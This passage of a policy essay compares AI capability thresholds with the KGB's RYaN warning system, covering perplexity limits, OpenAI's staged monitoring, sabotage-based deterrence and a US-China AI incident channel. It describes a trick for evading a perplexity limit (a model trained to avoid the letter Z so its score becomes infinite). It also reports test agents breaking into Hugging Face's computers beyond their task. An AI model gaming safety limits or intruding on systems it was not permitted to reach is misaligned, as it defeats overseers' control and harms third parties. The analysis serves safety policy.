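Pachocki wanted such a measure because new abilities have mostly appeared as models got better at prediction. He expected more to appear as loss fell, but did not know what they would be, and admitted that "we may not be testing for them today". A list of thresholds cannot include an ability that nobody has imagined. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a level of perplexity that none of them would go below until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

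Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

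Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considered loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, because it describes a model before reinforcement learning has taught it to solve scientific problems or write code as an assistant does. Kaplan also thought that a limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways of training models.

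There is good evidence for the first of these objections. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, had roughly the same loss, so a limit based on loss would have treated them as equals. Yet they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

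*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a company could evade a limit based on perplexity. It could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would then give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, and a single such token in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. That is the worst possible score, so no limit would apply to the model. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but might miss a subtler one.

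Even honest companies may get figures that are hard to compare. Suppose two models both give a sentence a probability of one in a million. If one splits it into three tokens, its perplexity is 100, and if the other splits it into six, its perplexity is 10. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. A fairly easy solution is to use the same text for everyone and divide by the number of characters instead of tokens.

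Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit. They accept that companies would keep discovering better training methods while it lasted and might advance very quickly once it ended. But they think the time gained would probably be worth it, and that companies could add other restrictions later.

The KGB's VRYAN model also reduced a complicated danger to one weighted total. Perplexity is a better measure because anyone with the model and the text can calculate it, without a committee choosing weights for factors such as steel production. But as a warning sign it has the same limitation, since it measures general strength and not a particular danger. If it had been the only limit, o3 would have passed. Its most defensible use is probably as a signal for when developers should search widely for abilities they have not thought of.

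### How far developers resemble the KGB

The problem of common causes also applies to AI. Lorica observes that falls in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, so one general improvement can bring a model closer to several thresholds at once. A company that counted each worrying score as a separate confirmation would repeat the mistake of counting one exercise as ten signs. But a general rise in ability, unlike an exercise, may itself be the danger, because it makes all the results more likely to be real. A leak of test answers is the innocent common cause to check for.

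Lists of AI thresholds are less rigid than the KGB's list, which kept useless entries because nobody dared to remove them. Anthropic's policy, for example, went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in July 2026. A developer that revises its thresholds so often can correct its mistakes, but it can also relax or remove a useful threshold, and may be tempted to when its next model is about to cross it.

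The people who report danger signs in AI may also have the opposite incentive from KGB officers. An officer in London had more to fear from missing a sign than from reporting a harmless one. In an AI company, finding a danger sign can delay a product that competitors are about to match, so employees have some reason to read doubtful evidence as reassuring. They also have a weaker incentive to exaggerate, because announcing that a model is dangerously capable advertises it. In both organisations the same people set the danger signs, judged whether they had appeared and reported the result, which is why outside testers matter.

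AI developers have a great advantage in being able to repeat their tests. They can measure how often a test raises a false alarm by running it on older models they know to be weak. The KGB could not check its indicators this way, because it could not rerun NATO's Able Archer exercise with and without hostile intent.

It is also safer for them to act on weak evidence. OpenAI monitors its models in stages, rather like American missile warning. Simple detectors check every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A missile warning also comes with a deadline, but unresolved doubt in that case might lead a president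 to launch, whereas OpenAI's staff can restart a paused training run the next day.

### Rules or judgement

The best argument for a preset threshold is that people choose it before they know what they will lose by following it. In August OpenAI could publish a list of measures the morning after reaching its conclusion, partly because it had decided years earlier what a Critical model would require. A manager who wants to release a model anyway has to argue against a written promise that employees, journalists and in some places regulators can read. If the company relied on judgement alone, the same manager would only have to find the evidence unconvincing.

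But applying a threshold still takes judgement. Somebody had to decide what counted as "many" well-protected systems and whether twenty recent flaws were a fair test, and OpenAI relied on experts as well as scores. Judgement is also the only protection against dangers that are missing from the list. People could see without a threshold that agents breaking into another company's computers was serious.

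A company can use both preset thresholds and human judgment without much conflict if it applies them to different decisions. When a model crosses a threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, this can automatically trigger measures that are easy to reverse, such as tighter security or a pause. People can then judge whether the evidence is good enough to lift those measures. This way, a mistaken judgment is more likely to prolong a delay than to lead to the release of a dangerous model. The same approach would not work for a government deciding whether to attack, because an attack can't be reversed.

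### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore disable the project before it succeeded. The three expected this threat to deter anyone from trying, and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

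They described a series of increasingly serious actions. A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI projects. It might then secretly corrupt a model's training so that the model performed poorly, and after that openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling. It could go further and bomb the data centre, but they thought this would probably be unnecessary.

All this depends on knowing which foreign projects are dangerous. A state could watch for several signs, but ordinary business activity can produce every one of them.

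| Sign in a rival country | What it might mean | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A huge new data centre | Training of a much stronger model | More customers for existing models |
| Large purchases of advanced chips | Preparation for a secret project | Stockpiling before export rules tighten |
| Leading researchers change jobs and stop publishing | Recruitment for a secret project | Higher pay and commercial secrecy |
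| A laboratory suddenly isolates its networks | A breakthrough that it wants to hide | Protection against theft |

Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing. If 95 per cent of dangerous projects and 90 per cent of ordinary large projects involve a new data centre, seeing one raises the odds of danger by only about 6 per cent. Nearly every large AI company is building data centres, but the absence of one is useful evidence because a dangerous project needs it.

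Changes in scientists' behavior have been a useful warning sign in the past. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb, and he was right. Their silence was informative because they had published freely until then. AI companies have kept much of their research secret for years, so silence from them is a weaker sign.

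The fourth sign in the table is a problem because a company can trigger it by being cautious. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, it isolated its testing environments, restricted access and strengthened the protection of the model itself. OpenAI announced these measures publicly, but a company that took them quietly would look, from abroad, much like one with a weapon to hide. Safety precautions could therefore become warning signs, as military precautions did.

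### Could a state attack by mistake?

Deterrence by sabotage requires each side to be ready to strike first, based on what it thinks its rival is about to build, whereas nuclear deterrence discourages striking first. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr were among those who questioned the nuclear analogy in 2025, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*.

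In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that states watching for signs of a bid for superintelligence could make both kinds of error. They might mistake a harmless project for such a bid and attack it. They might also miss a real one, since a breakthrough could come from better algorithms, which are much harder to see than buildings and chips. A similar surprise came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones although American export controls had limited the company's access to advanced chips.

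Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated some of this. They proposed that governments make clear in advance which escalating steps they might take, so that nobody would mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war, and that they build data centres far from cities. They also thought the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on spying alone. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence can work despite some uncertainty about what a rival is doing and exactly where the limits lie. They also thought foreign intelligence services could see a good deal of what happened inside the leading AI companies.

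The reply is most convincing about missed projects. A spy who can read a company's internal messages has the kind of access the KGB wanted in Washington and never had, and would not need to count trucks outside a data centre. This advantage may not last, because the safety frameworks give companies reasons to protect their models from theft, and better security leaves foreign governments more dependent on weak outward signs like these.

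The ladder reduces the harm of a false alarm, because wrongly spoiling a training run does far less damage than wrongly bombing a building. Evidence that justifies the first could be far too weak to justify the second. But the victim also has to interpret what happened, and training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model in 2024, nearly eight a day, and traced most of them to faulty hardware. A government that expected sabotage might mistake failures like these for an attack, and a government that had been sabotaged might not notice, in which case the attack would not deter it.

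Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw three lessons from the Cold War, all about deterrence: clear steps of escalation, targets away from cities, and inspection. They do not compare their plan with RYaN, but the comparison is relevant to the stage before deterrence, when an intelligence service has to decide whether it is looking at a threat. Officers ordered to report any sign of a rival's superintelligence project would have much the same reasons to send doubtful reports as the KGB's officers had in London. The search would also be difficult to end, since no observer could establish that a secret project did not exist.

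Inspection is therefore the most valuable of their proposals and the hardest to obtain. An inspector who could run tests on a rival's model would be in nearly the same position as its developer, able to repeat a doubtful result and write a new test. However, a state would have to let foreigners examine what may be its most valuable technology, and until it does, its rivals will be relying on signs they cannot check.

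### A channel for AI incidents

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced that it would hold a dialogue on AI with China and set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel cannot show whether a rival is secretly building superintelligence, since the rival could deny it. It could be more useful when an AI system does something its developers did not intend.

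The Hugging Face break-in is the sort of event it might handle. The agents were taking a test, and nobody had told them to attack that company. If they had entered the computers of a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's systems and would have had to decide whether it was an accident, a crime or the first step in an escalating campaign of sabotage. A prompt explanation, with technical details that the bank could check against its own records, would have been more useful than a general assurance of good intentions.

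The two governments could also use the channel to announce very large training runs in advance, as Washington and Moscow have announced missile launches since 1988. A notice would give observers an expected date and size to compare with what they saw, though it would not prove that the run was harmless.

Someone also has to answer a call on the AI channel, and that person has to know what has happened. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. The Watch Committee often could not find out what American forces were doing, even though it worked for the same government. An official on the AI channel would have to get the facts from a private company, possibly at night, while the company's staff might still be trying to reconstruct what the agents had done.
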